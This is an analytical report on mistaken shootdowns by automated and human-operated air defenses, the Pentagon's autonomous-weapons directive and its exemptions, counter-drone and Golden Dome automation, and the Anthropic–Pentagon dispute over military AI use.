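The judgment of David Carlson, captain of the frigate USS Sides about 18 miles away, is evidence against Crowe's view. Carlson had also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but judged it to be an airliner from its steady climb and lack of military radar signals. His decision was easier because Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass on his judgment because he assumed that Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture. This is a variant of automation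 bias, because Carlson deferred to another ship's system even though his judgment was correct and that system's data supported it.

The warnings were also of limited use. Cox counts seven on a military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on the air traffic control frequencies the pilot was using. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

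Fogarty recommended no discipline, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for starting the sea battle and letting an airliner fly into it. But Vincennes had entered Iranian waters in pursuit of the gunboats, which the Navy initially removed from the public report. Some other captains in the area thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the emergency.

### USS Gettysburg and the two Super Hornets

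A later Aegis shootdown happened in the Red Sea in the early hours of December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025.

USS Gettysburg had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The jet's two crew members watched the interceptor turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the crew of the other jet saw a missile coming and accelerated away. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. Air Force Times reported that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

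Two systems for locating friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. Identification friend or foe (IFF) worked only intermittently, and Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was faulty, so they took the missing "friend" signal as a sign that the jets were not friendly, when the problem was in their own equipment.

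The crew also lacked other sources of information, because Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and the radar on the early-warning plane overhead was malfunctioning. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and tagged the two jets "unknown". They were also expecting incoming weapons, because the Houthis had responded to that night's American airstrikes sooner than the crew had expected.

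The cruiser was in charge of the carrier group's air defense but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that night's strikes. The investigators found that this separation had left the ships poorly coordinated. When someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The investigators blamed the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but they accepted that earlier decisions had limited the captain's options. The Navy had removed Hodges from command in January 2025. It also found that the IFF fault affected other ships, and an officer told reporters that the Navy had since spent over $55 million fixing problems in Aegis.

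The two inquiries reached opposite verdicts on the captains partly because they used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had used, while the later investigators judged Hodges by all the information available to him. Rogers might well have failed that stricter test too, because the ship's consoles showed the correct altitude.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

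Three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, in the first days of the war. The Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses, but other press reports have blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The difference matters because a ground battery could have been in an automatic mode, while a fighter pilot would have had to decide to fire. No final official findings appear to be public.

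On December 4, 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. Its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). Central Command said the incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. The full investigation is still under way.

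Press reports go further than the official statement. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet. *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from another F-16. It is still unclear whether anything hit the aircraft directly. The Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

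Early official accounts of shootdowns can be badly wrong. Crowe initially said that Flight 655 was diving and outside its air corridor, but Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). So although the Kuwait and F-16 cases show that people still shoot down aircraft by mistake, it is too early to say why these mistakes happened.

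### The same causes, whoever decides

The better-documented cases resemble the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 closely, even though a computer launched the missiles in one of them.

| Case | Who or what fired | Identification failure | What the crew was missing | What the crew expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain and crew | Military IFF code attached to an airliner | Sides's judgment that it was an airliner | An air attack in support of the gunboats |
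| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | No IFF reply, and a jet labeled as a missile | A working link to the battalion's picture of the air | Iraqi missiles |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Computer, after an order to ready launchers | A false or mislabeled missile track | A radar plane's correct track | Heavy missile attacks |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain and crew | Faulty IFF, and jets tagged "unknown" | Knowledge that the jets were still in the air | Houthi drones and missiles |

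Better equipment helps only if the crew knows when it has failed. On Gettysburg, a clear warning that IFF was down might have made the crew doubt the "unknown" tags. The Tornado's crew in 2003 also didn't know that their own IFF had failed.

Expecting an attack is dangerous because it changes what even careful people conclude from weak evidence. To take invented numbers, suppose 90 percent of attackers and 45 percent of harmless aircraft ignore a radio warning. Silence then doubles the odds that an aircraft is hostile. An officer who first thought the chance was 5 percent should now think it is about 10 percent, which is little reason to shoot. An officer who started at 50 percent should now think it is 67 percent.

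A computer can have the same weakness, because people build their expectations into its criteria. In 2003, for example, Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. A person can revise an expectation during an engagement, though the crew of Vincennes did not, but an automatic mode keeps applying it until someone changes the settings.

### Why there is no fair error rate

To compare the error rates of human operators and automatic modes, we would need to know how many aircraft each had the chance to shoot at and how many each correctly spared. Militaries rarely publish either number.

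The Vincennes investigation gives partial figures. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control center in a single week that July. At that pace there would be about 92,000 flights in a year, and one shootdown a year would be a very low error rate per flight. That rate would include many flights that never came near an American warship, and many others that a ship's crew could easily recognize by their height and route.

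The error rate is very different if we count only the times a ship fired. The investigation mentions one other American ship that fired missiles at an aircraft in the Gulf that year, the cruiser USS Wainwright, which damaged an Iranian F-4 in April. If those were the only two cases, half of the engagements hit the wrong aircraft, compared with 18 percent for Patriot in 2003. But two engagements are too few to compare people with machines, because with one error in two, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent.

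Figures from recent fighting don't show how often people misidentify targets. According to Air Force Times, the investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, but the number of attacks is not the number of decisions to fire. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service counted 81 American aircraft, many of them drones, destroyed or damaged in the Iran war by October 5, 2026, but that count includes losses from all causes.

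Even complete counts would not make the comparison fair, because crews tend to use automatic modes against fast missiles and large raids, and to decide for themselves when aircraft are nearby and there is more time. An automatic mode could have a lower error rate because crews switch it off whenever an airliner might appear, or a higher one because they switch it on only in the most confusing battles.

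A fairer test would give trained crews and an automatic mode the same recorded tracks, including tracks of friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The Vincennes tapes show that a warship can record enough data for this, although investigators could not recover what the captain and two other senior officers had done at their consoles.

### What automatic fire may add

Automatic fire would have prevented some of these errors and made others worse. An automatic rule would have used the airliner's recorded altitude instead of a frightened sailor's report. The hypothetical rule in the earlier Aegis example covered tracks below 300 m and faster than 240 m/s, so it would not have matched Flight 655, which was flying at about 200 m/s at an altitude of about 4,000 m. But a rule to fire at any approaching track labeled "assumed enemy" would have matched it, because a sailor had given it that label minutes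 before the launch.

An automatic mode also fires as soon as a track meets its criteria. Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He let it approach from 20 miles away to about 10 before launching, which took roughly a minute and a half at its speed. A rule to fire at 20 miles would have removed that time. The delay did not save the airliner, because the new information that reached him was wrong.

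An automatic rule can also repeat one mistake on every aircraft. Suppose ten friendly jets are returning to a carrier. An officer has a separate 10 percent chance of misjudging each jet, while an automatic rule has a 10 percent chance of a fault that affects all of them. Either would shoot down one jet on average, but the officer would almost certainly not shoot down all ten, whereas the rule would fire at the whole group one time in ten.

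People's mistakes are not fully independent either. The crew of Gettysburg fired at two jets within about a minute because they had the same false belief about both. But they did not fire at the third jet they had targeted, just as one Patriot battery held fire on a second F/A-18 in 2003. An automatic mode would have fired at any jet that still met its criteria unless somebody stopped it, and that night it took almost five minutes for anyone to order a cease-fire.

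## The rules that permit automatic fire

The United States had operated automatic air defenses for about 30 years before the Pentagon adopted a general policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most weapons that choose their own targets. But it exempts defensive weapons that work much like Phalanx, C-RAM, Aegis and Patriot, which were already in use. The Pentagon reissued the directive on January 25, 2023, and AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces the newer text.

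### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator after someone switches it on. A weapon that an operator can override still counts. Phalanx and Patriot therefore meet the definition in automatic mode, as does Aegis in auto-special.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 version explains for the first time what such a group is. One particular flight of enemy aircraft qualifies, but a type of aircraft does not. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a clause-by-clause commentary, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. (Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version.)

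By this definition, an officer who approves firing at ten incoming missiles with a single order is using the weapon semi-autonomously. A captain who activates an Aegis rule against anything low, fast and inbound is using it autonomously, because the rule only describes a class of targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track, identify and rank targets, and time the shot. If the Patriot crew that destroyed the British Tornado in 2003 ordered the launch, as the official account indicates, that was semi-autonomous fire, even though they relied on the computer's wrong label. The definition requires a person to select the target, but not to have any independent way of checking what it is.

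### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticized the 2023 text for replacing "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will".

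In international talks, American diplomats have defended the flexible wording by arguing that the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. Phalanx gives this argument some support, since an operator has to approve shots at boats but not at missiles. But because the standard sets no minimum, almost any practice can meet it. The clause also applies to what a weapon's design allows operators to do, which may be much more than a crew has time to do in battle.

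Other clauses are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get input from an operator. The services must test it under realistic conditions, make its displays understandable and certify that its operators are trained. The Patriot units of 2003 would have struggled to meet these requirements, because tests had already shown misclassification and the Army's inquiry criticized the crews' training. Scharre points out, though, that the 2023 text softened the purpose of testing from "ensure" to "provide sufficient confidence".

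### The senior review

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, it needs the agreement of the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

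In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Under the 2012 text, three senior officials had to request a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of them can. The 2012 text also barred waivers of the legal review. The 2023 text omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to review each weapon's legality, and the waiver clause does not mention that paragraph.

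Outsiders can't judge how strict the review process is because they don't know how often officials have refused approval or demanded changes. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### Testing the exemption against the four systems

The main exemption for air defense has five conditions. The weapon must be "operator-supervised", engage "materiel targets", carry out "local defense", and intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". It must also protect an installation or platform with people on it.

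| Condition | Phalanx | C-RAM | Aegis in auto-special | Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can intervene | Yes, but often too late for the first burst | Yes, but with only seconds to do so | Yes, including after launch | Yes, including after launch |
| Materiel targets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Local defense | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule the crew activates | Depends on what the battery is protecting |
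| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes, against missiles | Yes | Yes, against sea-skimming missiles | Yes, against ballistic missiles |
| People at the protected place | The ship's crew | The base | The ship's crew | Yes at an air base, unclear for troops in the field |

C-RAM fits the rules best, because it fires only at incoming projectiles aimed at an occupied base. Phalanx fits nearly as well, but its first burst may be over within two seconds. The directive requires that an operator be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not define how much damage is unacceptable.

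The "materiel" condition excludes people as targets, but it does not protect people inside an aircraft, because the aircraft counts as equipment. Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets. The condition would not have protected the Navy F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003. An airliner is also materiel, so only the law of war and the rules of engagement protect it.

Aegis shows that the exemption covers particular uses of a weapon rather than the weapon itself. An Aegis rule for firing automatically at sea-skimming missiles near the ship meets every condition, but a rule for firing at high-flying aircraft 150 km away probably doesn't, because such aircraft are hardly local and leave the crew many minutes to decide. However, the glossary doesn't define "local" or "time-critical". Regional commanders must ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific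 approval, so in practice the limits of the exemption depend partly on the rules each captain approves.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously. The Army reportedly no longer uses Patriot's automatic mode, but as long as it keeps that mode for possible use, Patriot has to meet the conditions for local defense instead. It meets them when it protects an air base from ballistic missiles. It is less clear whether a field position near the front counts as an "installation", another term the directive leaves undefined.

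If the directive had existed in 2003, this exemption might well have covered the batteries that shot down the F/A-18, because their automatic mode was meant only for ballistic missiles. The exemption's conditions concern the targets commanders intend to hit, but the error came from software that showed a missile where there was none. The directive addresses such errors through its testing and training rules, which also apply to exempt weapons. The services must certify that operators are trained, and the Pentagon's testing office evaluates the weapons it oversees. But an exempt weapon can enter service without the three senior review officials checking the results.

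The exemption also does not depend on the kind of software. If the Army replaced Patriot's fixed classification rules with machine learning, the new version would need testing and a legal review, but as long as its intended use still met the conditions, it would not need the senior review.

### What the 2023 text changed

The 2012 exemption covered "static defense of manned installations" and "onboard defense of manned platforms". The 2023 version added "networked" defense, in which the weapon may be away from the base or ship it protects. This suits modern air defense, where the best launcher site may be far from the base. But it gives up a safeguard that Scharre and Horowitz stressed in 2015, namely that people on the same ship or base could physically disable a malfunctioning weapon.

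The 2023 text also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Scharre notes that the Pentagon could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and that the exemption applies even if an attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The older exemption can be justified by the danger to a destroyer's crew, who may die if the ship fires too late. That reason is hard to apply to an uncrewed ship, which risks only equipment by waiting for human approval, unless other people depend on the ship.

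Other changes tightened the rules. An approved weapon needs a new review if it is substantially modified, for example if its algorithms or intended targets change. Programs that claim an exemption must document why, before development and again before fielding. Scharre explains that the purchasing process previously had no step that required anyone to ask whether a weapon needed review.

The revision widened the directive's exemption for air defense but made no major change for most weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. A later Breaking Defense article described the new text, which grew from 15 pages to 24, as mainly clarifying the procedure without adding major new limits.

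### New orders and a proposed law in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, to keep up with AI. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention the exemption. The deadline was September 3, but no updated directive appears to be public.

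People who want to update the definitions of autonomous weapons disagree about how much to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs other weapons, because people still tend to picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or munition. Air defense has used such software for decades. In Aegis's auto-special mode, the ship's computers select the target, and the missile only flies to it. CSIS's definition would therefore change little for Aegis, but it could matter for networks that connect many separate weapons.

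Congress may also turn the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would codify the senior review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would define what human judgment requires, including a way to stop the weapon, a fallback to manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. A new database would track failures and near misses. It could have helped before 2003, when one Patriot unit's reports of false missiles did not reach another. However, the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department had proposed cutting by two-thirds.

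*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines. The directive requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's AI principles, so such lapses could affect weapons exempt from review as well as those that are reviewed.

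The next month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to speed up the purchase and fielding of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Faster purchasing would not by itself remove the senior review, which the directive requires in addition to all other approvals. The deputy secretary could still waive the review, and the directive does not require the Pentagon to announce a waiver.

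### Air defenses in the UN talks

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Many governments have taken care not to outlaw air defenses they already own.

One way to permit automatic air defenses is to exclude them from the definition of the weapons under discussion. China proposed in 2018 that the talks cover only weapons with several extreme features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Phalanx can be switched off, so it would not be covered. Russia argued in 2019 that existing highly automated systems should not face special restrictions. The American definition includes automatic air defenses, but the exemption means they do not need the senior review.

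The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include existing air defenses. In 2021, it called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of their use, and the situations in which they may be used, such as only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

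C-RAM comes close to meeting these limits, and so does a Phalanx gun far from civilian traffic. A system under a busy airline route would not meet them if its automatic mode can fire at aircraft. The American exemption has no condition about nearby civilians, although the law of war still requires commanders to consider them. The ICRC's limits would do less to prevent friendly fire, because a military jet is a lawful kind of target whichever side owns it.

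By 2025, the negotiators' draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition covers automatic air defense. The draft also included limits on targets, duration and area, similar to the ICRC's. The group was due to finish by the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but its mandate was only to draft elements of an agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, so American practice depends mainly on American policy and the general law of war.

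### Has air defense lowered the standard?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that militaries have gradually come to accept a minimal human role by using automated air defenses. In their view, standards emerge from what militaries do as well as what diplomats negotiate. If militaries treat a person who has seconds to veto a computer's choice as being in control, that becomes the standard for other weapons too.

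"Meaning-less Human Control" cites a catalogue of 28 air defense systems and a series of mistaken shootdowns, including Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot cases of 2003. It concludes that a supervisor needs to understand how the system works, know what is happening around it, and be able to question its output. The evidence from Patriot strongly supports this conclusion. The evidence that standards of human control have fallen is weaker. The catalogue shows what the systems can do, not how often crews let them do it, and people decided to fire at Flight 655. Showing a decline would also require evidence that earlier crews exercised better judgment, and the sailors who plotted raids by hand in 1945 were often overwhelmed.

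The directive itself is better evidence for their argument. In 2012, officials exempted a practice that already existed, and in 2023 they extended the exemption to weapons located away from the people they protect and to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. The evidence against the argument is that acceptance of automatic fire has also fallen at times. The Air Force took away Patriot batteries' authority to fire after 2003, and the Army reportedly stopped using the automatic mode.

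Defenders of the exemption can argue that it is narrow, that militaries have long experience with these weapons, and that the weapons save lives. They can cite the arithmetic of missile attacks, the nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in 2003, and the absence of any publicly known mistaken shootdown under auto-special. The argument is strongest for C-RAM and for ships under missile attack. It is weaker on testing, given how little the Army did about Patriot's test results before 2003. The claim that the exemption protects life also doesn't fit the clause on uncrewed vehicles very well.

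### What still needs approval

The exemption lets the Pentagon develop and field a supervised weapon that fires automatically at objects in close defense of people or uncrewed vehicles, without approval from the three senior officials. Crews still need permission to fire under their commanders' orders and rules of engagement, which can be much stricter, as they have been for Patriot.

The exemption from senior approval does not cover attack weapons. The small missile LOCAAS would have needed approval because it searched for launchers on its own instead of defending against an attack. An automatic gun that targets people would also need approval, even if it guarded a base. The directive bans neither weapon. Three officials could approve either one if they judged that it met the directive's requirements and the law of war, and in an urgent case the deputy secretary could let the military field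 it without their review.

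## How automatic fire is being extended to drones, Golden Dome and AI

The Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, flies at roughly 200 km/h, or 56 m/s. If a heavy machine gun can hit it from 1,500 m away, the gunner has about 27 seconds to fire before the drone passes overhead. That is enough time for a person to approve a shot, but the drones are cheap and arrive in large numbers, so approving every shot takes many people.

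Suppose a city has 200 gun turrets and wants someone at each of them day and night. With five people per turret to cover shifts and leave, that takes 1,000 trained operators. If each operator watches ten turrets by remote link, 100 people are enough, but when three drones come into range at once, the operator has only nine seconds for each drone. Automatic fire is tempting here because it saves labor, which is a weaker justification than having to stop a missile that nobody could react to in time.

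### Ukraine's AI turrets and interceptor drones

Sky Sentinel is a Ukrainian turret that combines a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors and AI software. According to the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), it costs $150,000 and saves expensive missiles for harder targets, but it has a short range and is vulnerable to bad weather. A Ukrainian officer cited by DroneXL (2025) said it had shot down at least six drones by June 2025.

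The turret's software finds and tracks the drone and aims the gun, but accounts differ on who fires, and it is unclear whether a soldier normally approves the shot. The U.S. Army paper says the turret engages targets autonomously, while DroneXL mentions only automatic aiming with "minimal human involvement". *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Drones*, published by the Ukrainian government platform UNITED24 Media, claims that any drone or missile approaching a city automatically becomes a target.

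Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed in May 2026 that other AI turrets were in combat use along the front line, according to OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI Turrets for Autonomous Drone Interception in Combat* (2026). They also shoot at drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable, which are immune to radio jamming. A month later, OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026) described combat trials of interceptor drones that automate 95 percent of an interception. Both sources are AI-generated summaries of news reports, so the details are uncertain.

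The 95 percent figure doesn't show how much control the operator keeps. If the remaining 5 percent is the decision to attack, a person still makes the most important choice, but if it is only the decision to launch an interceptor toward a raid, the machine may be choosing the target.

Many mistakes by these weapons would do little harm. A turret might waste ammunition on a bird or destroy a friendly drone, which has no crew. The serious risks are that it will hit a crewed aircraft flying low and slow, or that its bullets will come down on the city.

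### American counter-drone weapons

The U.S. Navy uses Phalanx against drones, but an operator has to approve shots at slow aircraft. Lasers are less mature. In 2024 the Army sent several 10-to-50-kilowatt lasers to the Middle East for trials, which exposed severe problems under real conditions, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). A laser has to stay on a drone for some seconds to disable it, so the order in which it engages targets matters a great deal.

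*Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) gives the example of FIREFLY, a counter-drone laser that an American contractor unveiled in 2024. The laser's specification covers what it can detect, track and defeat, but not what it should engage first. People or software elsewhere in the network have to decide that.

Human approval does not have to slow a laser much. Suppose a laser needs five seconds to disable a drone and two to turn to the next one, so it can disable about eight a minute. If an operator spends five seconds approving each target after the previous drone is disabled, the rate drops to five a minute. If the operator approves the next target while the laser is still firing at the current one, the rate stays close to eight.

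Gopalaswamy and Dant describe two American failures that had causes other than slow approval. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their intent, and nobody had the authority to act. The next month, an attack drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. An automatic mode would have helped at Tower 22 only if it could distinguish the two drones. Otherwise it would also have held fire, or risked shooting down the friendly one.

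### Why boost-phase defense leaves so little time

Golden Dome is a planned shield against missile attacks on the United States, ordered by President Trump in January 2025. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026), the order calls for large numbers of interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles in their boost phase. This is the first few minutes of flight, while the rocket engines are burning. The missile is bright then, and destroying it can stop all its warheads at once.

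The interceptor has to hit the missile before its warhead is moving fast enough to reach the United States. The American Physical Society calculated the timing, measured from launch, for two North Korean intercontinental missiles.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Earliest useful shot | 65 s | 45 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
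| Time left for the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed against ten missiles, with no time to decide | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Interceptors needed with 30 s to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume every interceptor works and leave out Alaska and the northernmost cities, which would need an interception 10 to 25 seconds earlier.

Thirty seconds of thought is expensive because an interceptor that leaves later cannot travel as far. Ignoring gravity, the distance it can cover is roughly

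d = v(t − v/2a)

where v is its final speed (4 km/s), a is its acceleration (10 times gravity) and t is its flight time. The term v/2a, about 20 seconds, allows for the time it spends getting up to speed. Each interceptor protects an area that grows with the square of d, so the number needed to cover the same region rises as that area shrinks.

For the Hwasong-15, cutting t from 220 to 190 seconds multiplies the number by (200/170)², or about 1.4. For the Hwasong-18, cutting it from 120 to 90 seconds multiplies the number by (100/70)², or about 2. The American Physical Society's totals rise by factors of 1.4 and 2.25, so the simple formula explains most of the increase.

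At the study's prices, an interceptor in orbit costs about $20 million to $32 million. Allowing thirty seconds to decide whether to fire at ten Hwasong-18 missiles would therefore require 20,000 more interceptors, costing roughly $400 billion to $650 billion. Cheaper launches might cut that by 90% or more, but the decision time would still raise the total cost by the same proportion, so designers could still save money by removing it.

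That time would be valuable even if a computer made the decision. The American Physical Society defines it as time to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, some other missile or a trick. In an April 2026 talk, *The "Golden Dome"*, physicists estimated that a defense would usually need at least 30 seconds after the earliest possible shot to determine whether a rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack trajectory. A system that fires as soon as it can would often do so before it could rule out a test or a satellite launch.

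The defenders might fire at once and call the interceptor off if the rocket turned out to be harmless, much as Aegis and Patriot crews can destroy their own missiles in flight. An enemy could then launch decoy rockets to use up interceptors before the real attack. Even when an interceptor hits its target, a warhead that survives the collision may fall short and explode in China, Russia, Canada or another part of the United States.

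Stein and colleagues think these interceptors would be expensive and easy to circumvent. If they are right, automatic fire would not make the idea workable, because it solves only the timing problem.

### What officials have said about human control

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told senators in April 2026 that it would have an operational capability by summer 2028 and cost an estimated $183 billion. The hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), records a plan to automate the network and use AI to improve fire-control solutions. Nobody at the hearing discussed whether a person would approve each shot.

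General Guetlein was more specific in September. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the military can move toward more automation as the threat accelerates. This resembles an Aegis captain's plan to keep automatic firing rules ready for a large raid.

A surprise attack begins in peacetime, so someone has to recognize it and switch to automatic fire within seconds of the launches appearing, or the interceptors will miss the first missiles. Commanders could switch earlier, during a crisis, but that is when mistakenly firing at a Chinese or Russian rocket would be most dangerous.

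Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the program, ask who would decide that the threat has accelerated and what would happen if an enemy learned what triggers the switch. They recommend writing and rehearsing the rules in advance, and cite Israel's automatic public warnings as a model. The comparison is limited because a false launch could start a war, while a false warning sends people to shelters.

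Others want to go further. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argues that Golden Dome's command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Wald, an industry speaker, wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut a crew from a dozen to "two men in a can" (Defense One, 2025). A two-person crew would be about the size of the Patriot crews of 2003, which the Army later decided were too small to run an engagement safely.

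The Army's preparations are at an early stage. In 2025 Lieutenant General Francisco Lozano said the Army would define what operators do at each terminal of IBCS, its new air defense network, before adding AI and autonomy (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025).

Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors do not exist yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). Twelve companies have agreements worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes by 2028. If the Pentagon deploys the interceptors, it will be hard to call a constellation around the whole Earth "local defense", which Directive 3000.09 requires for its main air defense exemption.

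### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Missile defense also became an argument in a wider dispute over military AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, let the Pentagon use it on classified networks but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded permission for any lawful use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI was "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). The Pentagon replied that it follows the law and that no company may dictate its operational decisions. In OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), Anthropic said the Pentagon's proposed compromise would have let the department disregard the safeguards at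 will.

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract allowed missile defense.

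On a podcast in March, Michael said that a defender might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator, and that an automated response in space would carry little risk (quoted in The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*). He also told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had been amenable on this point.

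Officials cited missile defense to argue for wider permission, but both sides' accounts suggest that Anthropic was willing to allow missile defense. The example therefore does little to show that the Pentagon needed permission for other autonomous weapons. An unnamed official made a stronger argument, telling Albergotti that "You can't lead tactical ops by exception". No contract can list every emergency in advance, and a commander may not have time to ask for an amendment.

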